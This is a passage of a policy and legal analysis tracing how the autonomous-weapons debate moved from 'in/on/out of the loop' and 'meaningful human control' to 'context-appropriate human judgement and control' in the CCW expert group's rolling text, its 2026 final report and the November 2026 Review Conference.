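| Question | Short mission | Long mission |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the area? | 5 by 5 km of desert | 50 by 50 km, including a town |
| How long does the search last? | 10 minutes | 2.5 hours |
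| What does it attack? | One type of military radar | The same type |
| What does the user know? | Where the radar is and what stands near it | That there are several radars, but not where |

The human's position in the loop is the same in both missions, however the loop is defined. But the second mission covers an area a hundred times as large, and its search lasts fifteen times as long.

The type of target counts in favour of both missions. In its 2018 working paper, the United States pointed out that some military equipment emits electromagnetic signals that civilian objects generally do not, and that many states have used weapons that home in on enemy radars. A reliable signature helps with distinction but much less with proportionality, because it gives the munition no information about an apartment block beside the radar. UNIDIR observed more generally that weapons meant for use against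 equipment can still severely harm civilians in a city.

The user's information becomes less reliable over time. Suppose that events which would change her judgement, such as an ambulance stopping next to the radar, happen at random at a given site, on average once every five hours. The chance that her information is still accurate after t hours is then e^(−t/5), which is 97 per cent after ten minutes and 61 per cent after two and a half hours. The second figure is too high for the long mission, because on that mission she had no information about the site to begin with.

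The American government also recognises that this second situation is different. Its *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists separately the use of autonomous functions to engage specific targets that the operator "did not know of" when she activated the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini go further, arguing that the conditions that justified launching a loitering weapon may change quickly while it is in the air, and that a state cannot meet its duty of care towards civilians if nobody can then influence what happens.

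There is no agreement on what a mission needs to meet the standard of meaningful human control. The short mission looks much better than the long one, but a lawyer who wanted to approve the long one could argue that the user knew enough because the target was so distinctive. Cook thinks the standard is "useless, and potentially harmful" until it is refined, and proposes a test of time, geography and discernment. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a human to select each target by default, and they treat loitering as a strong reason not to relax that requirement. Even the short mission would probably need a special exception under their rule.

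### Weapons and attacks

The weapon is the same in both missions but the legal risk differs, and this is the main point of the third explanation. The American delegation gave this reason itself in 2017, when it wrote that a definition based on the sophistication of the machine's intelligence would "incorrectly focus on the machine". It said that what matters for the law is how human beings use the weapon and what they expect it to do. The United States repeated the passage in 2024, when it also rejected definitions based on "levels" of autonomy.

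Loop positions are a rough scale of such levels, so the argument applies to them. The United States used the argument to resist technical definitions of the weapon, but it also opposed a general standard of human control, such as meaningful human control.

Williams (2015), in *Democracy and regulating autonomous weapons*, shows how unstable such definitions are. Patriot and Phalanx seem to count as autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, but they were only automated under the British Ministry of Defence's, which required something close to human awareness of a situation. Williams compares a system that destroys a ballistic missile inside a defined volume of air with one that helps friendly soldiers suppress insurgents among the civilians of a city block and captures the insurgents alive where possible. He argues that autonomy depends on context, unlike the defining features of a blinding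 laser or a chemical weapon. He therefore doubts that states can agree on a fixed category of autonomous weapons and apply special rules to it.

The same reasoning can make an autonomous weapon look ordinary. In its 2018 working paper, the United States imagined one that could operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex. Since the whole complex is a military objective, the weapon would resemble artillery fired at an area of land. The attack would not be unlawful just because a human was out of the loop for every shot.

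However, IHL sorts weapons as well as judging attacks, since it includes legal reviews of new weapons and the CCW's protocols. Using a blinding laser, for example, is unlawful whatever the circumstances of the attack. Governments that wanted a treaty also had practical reasons to think about categories, since a ban on a class of weapons applies before anyone has launched an attack.

The new phrase did not always direct delegates towards attacks. Norway used "meaningful human control" in 2014 to define a class of weapons, and the United Kingdom promised such control over all its weapons. Loop terms could describe a single attack equally well, since a crew could be on the loop for the first rocket and out of it for the third. The attack is the better unit for most legal questions, but few delegates seem to have chosen "meaningful human control" for that reason.

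### Agreement before definition

Argentina wanted to focus on meaningful human control in 2014 partly because the weapons were so hard to define. Of the reasons delegates gave, this one most clearly matches one of the four explanations. Amoroso and Tamburrini later made a similar argument in academic work, writing that the phrase lets people avoid the distinction between autonomy and automation and has a "constructive ambiguity" that can bridge different positions.

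Other participants also wanted to proceed without a definition, though they differed on what they wanted instead. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) told the expert group that it did not need a working definition, because IHL already regulated the use of weapons. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) advised the British government not to rush into a new definition and to spell out the human control it thought necessary. The old British definition required a machine that could understand "higher level intent and direction". Nobody could build such a machine in the foreseeable future, so ministers could say they had no plans to acquire autonomous weapons and still leave the armed forces free to develop anything they wanted.

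Scharre (2017), in *Remarks to UN on Autonomous Weapons*, told delegates that the specific term for human control was "less important" than exploring why humans should be involved.

Governments also wanted to keep weapons they already had. Horowitz and Scharre thought states were unlikely to adopt any definition of meaningful human control that ruled out weapons in uncontroversial use. Requiring a human in the loop for every shot would have outlawed supervised defensive weapons that at least 30 countries had. A requirement for meaningful human control would not obviously have outlawed them, and Norway had already found meaningful human control compatible with some highly automatic weapons.

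This argument works well against "in the loop" but less well against the rule Sweden and the Holy See supported, that humans should never be out of the loop. That rule would have allowed supervised defences. The existing weapons it banned would mainly have been loitering munitions like the Harpy and some munitions that choose a target after launch, such as sensor-fused shells. Few governments would have had to give up much, but some of them were important military powers that could block a consensus.

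Because the term was ambiguous, states that agreed on the words might not have agreed on anything else. Pakistan objected to this vagueness in 2014. In April 2018, Human Rights Watch reported that virtually all states wanted to maintain human control over the use of force. Four months later, the United States complained in its working paper that "human control" was open to divergent interpretations and that emphasizing it would obscure the real problems. Human Rights Watch (2020) found that at least three-quarters of states in that year's discussions focused on human control, but that tally only measures how popular the term was. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who support the requirement, admitted in 2019 that it was still "little more than an empty box".

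### Too strict or already the law

Horowitz and Scharre warned early on that, without a definition, "meaningful human control" might be no more than a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". At best, the debate would shift to what "meaningful" meant. Governments might also believe they had solved a problem they had only named, and an unclear term in an international agreement could lead to bad policy.

Horowitz and Scharre noticed that supporters of meaningful human control disagreed about what kind of rule it was. Some regarded it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that they could comply with existing law. Others wanted an additional legal requirement, under which a weapon could satisfy distinction, proportionality and every other rule and still be illegal. Horowitz and Scharre asked what problem would be left for this extra requirement to solve. They found three answers in the literature: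 nobody might be accountable for a malfunction, humans should keep moral responsibility for killing, and a faulty autonomous weapon might attack many wrong targets before anyone stopped it.

Attempts to define the phrase precisely also ran into trouble. In May 2014, ICRAC said that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to suspend the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have lacked perfect awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can recall a stone after throwing it. Because weapons have almost never met ICRAC's standard, it cannot be used to identify what is new about autonomy.

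Their own, more modest definition requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, with enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful. It also requires designers to build and test the weapon, and armed forces to train its operators, so that they can control it effectively. But a lenient definition is open to the opposite complaint. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway?* criticizes a similar requirement to gather information about the target and the weapon's effects, because the law of armed conflict already imposes it. If "enough information" means whatever the law requires, the new standard adds nothing on that point.

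So a strict version of meaningful human control bans weapons that almost everyone accepts, and a lenient one repeats the law. Supporters can reply that repeating the law has some value if armed forces start to interpret it loosely, as Moyes feared they would with the word "attack". They still need a version between the two extremes, which the phrase itself does not define.

Horowitz and Scharre are less convincing about existing weapons. They list supervised air defences among the cases in which people make informed decisions and have effective control. Yet in a footnote they give the Patriot, one of those defences, as their example of a possible accountability gap. If a definition is based on how armed forces use weapons today, current practice will meet it, including the parts that do not work.

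### The American case for judgement

The American government objected to more than the wording. Its 2018 working paper argued that even meaningful control is not enough. It described an operator who has meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon but only presses a button by reflex to approve the strikes the weapon recommends, and so exercises little or no judgement over the use of force. Article 36 had used almost the same example to show that a human in the loop may have no meaningful control.

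They also argued that a person can exercise more judgement by controlling less. If a machine takes over basic tasks, the operator has more time to understand the wider situation. The US Air Force has a system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot once the danger has passed. The pilot has no control for a few seconds, but the system does what she would want. The working paper similarly claimed that missiles and shells that find their own targets can carry out the intentions of the people who fire them better than unguided weapons can.

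The United States therefore sees control as a means of ensuring that force carries out the intentions of commanders and operators, and says it should not be "an end in itself". The human involvement this takes varies between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon, so the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate" levels of judgement and sets no fixed amount. A Phalanx gun can hit an incoming missile faster and more accurately than a human gunner, so less human involvement may be more appropriate there. The Americans added that new standards might be obsolete soon after states wrote them.

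This disagreement is partly about words. Article 36 would say that someone who presses a button by reflex never had meaningful control, and the working paper calls her control meaningful only because it uses "control" to mean command of the machinery. The directive also contains rules that look a lot like limits on control. For instance, weapons must complete an engagement in the time the commander and operator intended, and otherwise stop or request human input. DiNapoli, who wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control, thinks it already applies such a standard in practice, though disjointedly.

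The main disagreement is about whether to require a minimum level of human involvement. An "appropriate" level can fall as well as rise, and the working paper expected automation to become the better choice in more situations as engineers improved it. It also said that people remain responsible for their decisions to use force, however sophisticated the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that criminal courts could always hold them responsible. A commander might plead that the machine behaved unpredictably or that she played only a limited part, and prosecutors might be unable to prove the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. Human Rights Watch preferred "control" in 2020 because it considered the word stronger and broader than "judgment". The United States had already argued that someone who presses a button can have control without using judgment.

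### The pilot who never sees the target

Merel Ekelhof's objection comes from studying how armed forces select targets. She spoke with more than 50 practitioners, took part in courses and observed exercises and war games. In a 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, which does not speak for the organisation, she described a routine mission. An F-16 has to attack a military compound at night, in heavy rain and under thick cloud, with bombs that steer themselves to satellite coordinates.

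Before take-off, intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander examine and approve the target. Others estimate the harm to civilians and recommend the weapons. The pilot receives a package with the results. She flies to the zone from which the bombs can reach the target compound, the computer suggests when to release them, and she presses a switch. She will probably not see the target, and during the flight she gathers no intelligence about it and does no legal analysis.

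The pilot is in the loop, because the bombs will not drop without her. It is harder to say whether she has meaningful human control. Ekelhof thinks one could argue that pressing a switch at a computer's suggestion is not an informed decision, or that it is, because the pilot expects a particular weapon to have a particular effect on a known target. Ekelhof concludes that people should instead ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions, since it distributes that control among many people and sometimes machines. A new rule that misunderstood this practice might weaken existing law.

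She developed the argument in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), concluding that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. Others had reached similar positions. In *NATO's targeting process* (2015), Roorda presented that process as a way to ensure human control over autonomous weapons. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, used recent US operations to argue for a wider framework of human control.

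This objection is strong against any test that covers only the operator, as the loop terms usually do. It is weaker against the version of meaningful human control that Roff and Moyes had published in 2016, which already included design, training and planning. Horowitz and Scharre had also considered a pilot who strikes a target that others chose, and they assigned responsibility for each decision to the person who made it.

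The mission also suits the argument unusually well. The compound does not move and people have approved it as a target, whereas nobody has approved the particular radar that a loitering munition will find two hours after launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that control at the planning stage may be enough for known targets that an armed force can map in advance, but find it largely unhelpful for targets of opportunity. Ekelhof agrees that the pilot's role may be very different in such missions, though she adds that even then a pilot sometimes does not know what type of target she is attacking. Her evidence shows that today's pilots may exercise less control than diplomats imagine. That could be taken as a reason to lower the standard for autonomous weapons, but Bode and Watts took it as a reason to look harder at current practice.

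### What an inspector could check

The loop terms have one practical advantage, which is that an inspector with access to a weapon could check whether it needs a human signal before it fires and whether it has a button that stops it. Checking for meaningful human control would require knowing what a commander knew about a particular area on a particular day, and armed forces seldom share that. UNIDIR asked in 2014 how states could verify any norm they adopted and suggested starting with the reporting rules for existing weapons.

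A loop term can work well when there is only one decision and everyone knows who makes it. DiNapoli cites a 2024 White House framework that forbids US agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. It is fairly clear which decision this loop contains.

For most weapons the check is less reliable than it looks. The South Korean sentry gun could reportedly change category with a setting, and its owner could switch it back after the inspector left. An inspector can confirm that a button exists, but she can't tell whether the operator thinks before pressing it. A weapon that leaves humans out of the loop also isn't necessarily bad. The philosopher Nathan Wood argues that armed forces can permissibly use some systems that select and engage targets without human oversight at the time.

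Amoroso and Tamburrini would keep the part that people can check and put it inside the broader standard. They adapt a scale by Noel Sharkey that has five levels:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a human chooses one.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks while a human supervises and can override it.
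5. A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement.

The last two levels are "on" and "out of" the loop. The first three all count as "in the loop", but the scale separates a person who chooses a target from one who only approves the machine's choice. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require one of the top two levels by default and allow lower ones as agreed exceptions. Approval might be enough for a target that people had chosen at the planning stage, and supervision for a purely defensive system such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets.

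They suggest that states might have to tell one another which weapons they exempt from the default and why. Other governments could compare such a declaration with the weapon's design, but they would still have to trust that the commander knew the target area.

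## From "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", 2017–2026

The CCW's parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in December 2016. The group works by consensus, and the United States kept objecting to "meaningful human control", so the phrase did not enter the group's agreed texts. The group wrote first about "human-machine interaction" and later about "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It seems to have changed the second phrase before adopting a report in September 2026.

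### Interaction instead of control, 2017–2019

The parties had planned ten days of meetings for 2017, but some had not paid their dues, so the group met for only five days, in November. Delegates brought the same rival terms as before. The United States kept to "appropriate levels of human judgment", many others wanted human control with various adjectives, and some wanted to define the weapon first. The group did not choose among these positions but agreed to study "human-machine interaction" the next year. The American working paper of 2018 took its title from that agenda item.

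Hardly anyone could object to the word "interaction", because it describes the role of both an operator who approves every shot and an engineer who finished work on the weapon ten years before the war.

In 2018 the group's chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, drew a chart of the points at which people can act on a weapon during its life. The version in that year's report has six:

1. Political direction before anyone develops the weapon
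2. Research and development
3. Testing, evaluation and certification
4. Deployment, training, command and control
5. Use and abort
6. Assessment after use

The loop terms mostly describe what happens during use and abort. The user of a Harpy is out of the loop once the munition is searching on its own, but people have already acted at the chart's four earlier points. The chart therefore covered the programmers and officers Alston had asked about in 2010. But it set no minimum for human involvement at any point, so a government could argue that careful testing made up for having no operator.

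The group agreed on ten possible guiding principles in 2018. In 2019 it added another, on human-machine interaction, and the CCW's parties endorsed all eleven that November. Under the added principle, interaction "may take various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life, and it should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. States should consider several factors when deciding its "quality and extent", including the operational context and what the weapon can do. Other principles keep humans responsible for decisions to use weapons and require a responsible chain of human command and control, but none of the eleven contains the phrase "meaningful human control".

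The reference to operational context is a plausible source of "context-appropriate". It also moved the group closer to the American view that the right amount of human involvement varies from case to case. The ICRC wanted something more definite, and in 2021 it asked for fixed limits on targets, duration and area.

Some of that came in May 2023, when the group concluded, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), that states must comply with international law throughout the life of such weapons. In its report, the group also told states to limit, where necessary, the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. A commander sets these limits before the weapon selects a target.

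### The rolling text

Later in 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements could end up in a treaty or a non-binding document. The new chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft divided into numbered boxes at the second session of 2024. He revised it repeatedly, so delegates called it the rolling text.

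At first, the human role was part of a prohibition. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises a version dated 8 November 2024, which called human control and judgement essential to the use and effects of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). That version prohibited states from using LAWS that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement".

A full revision followed on 12 May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists further proposals from that September, but they concerned Box I, which described the weapon. The formula was then in Box II, which restated existing IHL. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that for the version of 18 December 2025, In den Bosch moved it to Box III, which covers obligations specific to LAWS.

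The move bears on the question Horowitz and Scharre had raised in 2015, whether meaningful human control was a way of complying with existing law or an additional rule. In Box II the formula looked like an existing legal duty for everyone, while in Box III it looked more like a new rule, which could be stricter but would bind only the states that accepted it.

By December the ban on weapons without context-appropriate control had also gone. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) still prohibits three things: using LAWS that cannot comply with IHL, using them when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires, and making civilians the object of an attack. The human role comes after these prohibitions, in two paragraphs with different force. Context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law.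 States "should" ensure it through measures that include the following:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations".
- Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
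- Somebody can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

A later paragraph would apply the same judgement and control across the weapon's whole life, so a shorter form of Gill's chart remained in the text. The whole text was provisional, because under its preamble "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

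| Version | Place of the human role | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2024 | Among the prohibitions, and in a general statement | No use of LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement |
| 12 May 2025 | With existing IHL | Context-appropriate human judgement and control |
| 18 December 2025 | With obligations specific to LAWS | The same formula, which "is needed" and which states "should" ensure |

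### What "context-appropriate" allows

Under the December text, a weapon is a LAWS if it can identify, select and engage a target without an operator stepping in. The judgement and control the text calls for therefore cannot consist of approving each target, because a weapon that needed such approval would not be a LAWS. A rule requiring a human in the loop would ban the whole class, whereas the text regulates most of it.

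It does not require a human on the loop either. A supervisor who can switch the weapon off would satisfy the measure on deactivation, but so would a timer that makes the weapon destroy itself. A commander who chooses the targets, area and duration, then launches the weapon and does not supervise it, is out of the loop, but she could still meet every measure on the list if her choices were good enough.

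A limit set in advance sometimes prevents more wrongful attacks than a supervisor does, so this is less lax than it sounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon can attack up to 40 vehicles in one mission, and that in one mission out of 200 a software fault makes it mistake every lorry for a military one. With no limit and no supervisor, the faulty mission leads to 40 wrongful attacks, an average of 40/200 = 0.2 per mission. If the commander allows only five attacks, the average falls to 5/200 = 0.025. A supervisor who spots the fault and stops the weapon after the first attack lowers it further, to 0.005. But a supervisor who needs ten attacks to notice the fault lowers it only to 0.05, twice the average under the five-attack limit, which needs no supervisor. However, the limit also stops the weapon after five attacks in the other 199 missions.

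The problem is that the text sets no numerical limits. The two imaginary Harpy missions, the short one over desert and the long one over a much larger area that includes a town, both have a defined perimeter, a limited duration and a military type of target. The only ground for rejecting the long mission is that nobody can "adequately" anticipate its effects. "Adequately" is as open to interpretation as "meaningful" was, and a lawyer who wanted to approve the long mission would argue about it in the same way.

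Context can also raise the standard of control, as the British rules for the Brimstone missile in Afghanistan showed. But Moyes had preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate" because what counts as appropriate depends on context, and whoever uses the weapon is the first to decide what that context is.

Delegates knew that the formula was unsettled. In den Bosch discussed how it related to the critical functions in a background paper for the 2025 session, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes further debate that September about its meaning. Even so, 42 states declared on the last day of that session that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. The formula had given the group something to work on, much as "meaningful human control" had in 2014.

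In March 2026 the campaign, by then called Stop Killer Robots, told delegates that the central issue was how to keep the quality and substance of human decisions from eroding. WILPF, the women's peace league that runs Reaching Critical Will, also reported that Belgium had warned against a "consensus spree" of deleted paragraphs. On 1 September, during the final session, the South Korean peace education organisation PEACEMOMO and the German Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung held a side event whose title, as UNODA lists it, included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

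### The last week

In den Bosch had circulated a draft final report on 7 July. In August the ICRC (2026) asked the group to keep the draft's description of LAWS and its four paragraphs of prohibitions. One of those paragraphs was gone by the morning of 3 September. Austria regretted its removal and said it covered "manufacturing and other issues", so it was probably the successor to a December clause under which states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL.

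The chair gave his reasons in the plenary, according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He said some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. He therefore removed the paragraph and left it for possible negotiations later.

Fifteen delegations gave first reactions that morning. South Korea, France and Canada could accept the draft as it stood. Switzerland saw a "possible landing zone" but warned that further deletions might upset the balance. Brazil and Belgium gave similar warnings. The United States liked the overall approach but wanted to work on how the text stated the law. Nobody discussed the human role in detail, because In den Bosch had reserved those paragraphs for an informal session that evening.

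The chair's decision leaves a gap in the record. The UN transcribed the formal meetings, but the group settled its most disputed wording elsewhere, and UNODA lists no formal session for Friday morning. What happened has to come from participants' accounts. They agree that the text became weaker. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes, and gives these results:

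- The final report no longer refers to design and development.
- It covers only IHL, where earlier drafts had covered international law in general.
- It no longer mentions ethical considerations.
- It no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

The December text contains the first three of these elements but none of the four technical words, which must have been added during 2026 and were soon cut. Armenia was still praising the draft's safeguards on reliability on the morning of 3 September, so at least the reliability wording was probably cut in the last two days.

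According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on conference documents, the ICRC later wrote that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but was also missing from the final text. In the ICRC's view, the group had only confirmed general principles of IHL and had not agreed on the substance of prohibitions and restrictions.

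Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that three years of work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours" (The Straits Times, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*). Reuters also reported that Washington had sought flexibility on the exercise of human judgment, among other things. The following week, Austria also complained that a few delegations had introduced changes, some of them fundamental, "at last minute".

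The group formally adopted the report on Friday 4 September, although the meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday. In den Bosch had asked delegates to "stop the clock", a diplomatic convention that treats the last day of a meeting as continuing until the business is done.

### The clause on control in the final report

People who worked on the final text described its clause on the human role in very similar terms. In den Bosch told a preparatory committee the next week that the elements require control and human judgement "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict" and specify how people exercise them. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey also spoke of "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch wrote that the report affirms that compliance with international law requires "human control and judgment".

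None of them said "context-appropriate", which suggests that the group dropped the adjective along with "meaningful". Speakers sometimes shorten set phrases, so this is only an inference about the wording of the official report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The transcripts may also contain errors, because the UN produces them by automatic speech recognition and warns that they are not official records. In the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, which covers the preparatory committee, the chair first appears to require "controlling human judgment", but a few words later the transcript has "such control and human judgment", which makes sense and matches Turkey's wording.

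If the official text also has that word order, it differs slightly from the December formula, and a lawyer might use the difference. "Human" naturally covers both nouns in "human judgement and control", but strictly covers only "judgement" in "control and human judgement". The second wording therefore leaves room for automatic control, such as a device that shuts the weapon down outside its area. Human Rights Watch evidently read the clause as requiring human control, and the requirement of a responsible human chain of command supports that reading.

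The final report refers to law more narrowly than the December text, which referred to international law, "in particular IHL". Human Rights Watch reads the final report as covering IHL alone, but the chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", might include some human rights law that still applies in wartime. Neither reading covers policing, which was a large part of Heyns's concern.

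The measures are mostly the same as December's. According to 日本時事新聞, states are to operate LAWS under responsible human command and control, limit the scale, targets, duration and area appropriately, make it possible as far as feasible to stop or neutralise the weapon, and guard against automation bias. These measures do not require a person to approve or watch each attack.

### Turkey's reading

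Turkey put that point on the record. On the last evening, before the adoption, its delegate read out the understandings on which Turkey would join the consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, she said that references to control and human judgment did not create legal standards beyond existing IHL or require "constant direct human control" from launch to impact. She added that weapons could still act autonomously within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand, including for navigation and self-protection.

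The chair agreed to put the statement on the record, and nobody responded when he asked whether anyone else wanted to speak. That does not make it the group's interpretation, because a state can attach its own understanding to a text without binding the others, and silence late on the last day is weak evidence of agreement. Turkey also had its own reasons, as it is not a party to the first Additional Protocol, did not want the text to imply that the protocol's rules bound it as customary law, and opposed a binding instrument on LAWS.

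However, Turkey was probably describing the text correctly on constant control. The December draft already let people exercise control through limits set before launch, and nobody has reported that the final version was stricter. A government that wanted a human on the loop for every LAWS would have had to get that into the text, and Turkey, Russia and the United States seem unlikely to have accepted it. Russia told the preparatory committee that human control was important and that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves.

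### Which weapons the clause covers

The final report, like the December draft, first describes the weapons to which the requirement applies. The chair explained this description, paragraph 25, just before Turkey spoke. He said it depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, not on its designers' purpose. It therefore covers the South Korean sentry gun that could reportedly change category with a setting, because the gun remains capable of firing on its own whichever setting is chosen.

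But the paragraph makes an exception, which 日本時事新聞 summarises as cases in which the people who plan or carry out an attack determine the specific target and the timing. The chair's explanation extends this to a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation these people have identified, but not to a category of objects from which the system itself picks what to attack. The exception may therefore apply if a crew finds a particular column of tanks and fires at it, but a weapon launched against any tank in the valley is a LAWS.

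The resulting description does not match the loop terms. It covers a Patriot battery in automatic mode, which selects its own targets, even though the crew is on the loop. A commander who fires a sensor-fused shell at a column she has just located is out of the loop when the shell selects a vehicle, yet the description may not cover the shell. The exception makes sense if what matters is whether people knew what they were attacking, as Article 36 had argued about attacks in 2013. It is harder to reconcile with the chair's insistence on capability, because the commander's knowledge does not change what the shell can do. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2026 post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

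### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch, and 70 of them were among the CCW's 128 parties. On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee had voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the parties to negotiate an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. Any of the five that was a party to the CCW could block a decision there.

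The parties had several proposals in front of them, which 日本時事新聞 compares:

| Proposal or decision | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
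| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument, without prejudging its nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

The United States argued that a non-binding document would be easier to revise as technology changed, and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven states answered that negotiators could settle the open questions during the talks, and that there was no point in repeating the discussion first. Austria had already told the preparatory committee that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing.

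The decision gives neither side what it wanted on legal force. The GGE has two years to elaborate, by consensus, an instrument setting out how IHL applies to LAWS and how states should implement it. It must also consider whether IHL needs codifying and developing, and recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The conference endorsed the September elements, so the group starts from their clause on control and human judgement. Its first session runs from 1 to 5 March 2027.

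This is still a step beyond the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements. Some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate", Thöni told reporters, and the parties settled on a word that Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* translates as "develop". The parties could not adopt the conference's agenda and rules of procedure, and they never formally reviewed how the convention was working.

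The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding treaty was "still open", though the Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", Anews reported, and called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. Stop Killer Robots criticised a "watered-down mandate", Yeni Şafak reported. Van Rooijen warned in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) that postponing a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

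Campaigners still use "meaningful human control" in their own demands. Human Rights Watch wrote in September that the need for it was urgent. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, as well as those that target people. It uses "meaningfully" to define a class of weapons, whereas Article 36 originally used "meaningful" to describe control over individual attacks.

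### Who still says "loop"

The rolling text of December 2025 contains none of the three loop terms. None of the fifteen delegations that spoke on the morning of 3 September 2026 used any of them, although they included the United States and the United Kingdom, whose officers know the terms well. Turkey said "constant direct human control" where a delegate in 2014 might have said "in the loop". At the preparatory committee, Russia spoke of human control over how the weapons function, and Austria said humans "must always remain in control".

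These were prepared statements about a draft that did not contain the loop terms, so delegates had little reason to use them. They may well have used the terms as shorthand in the untranscribed evening sessions.

Outside these meetings, American officials and lawyers still use the terms when discussing national policy, as the White House did in its 2024 framework on the subject of nuclear decisions. In 2026 DiNapoli argued, using all three terms, that the Pentagon should stop using them.
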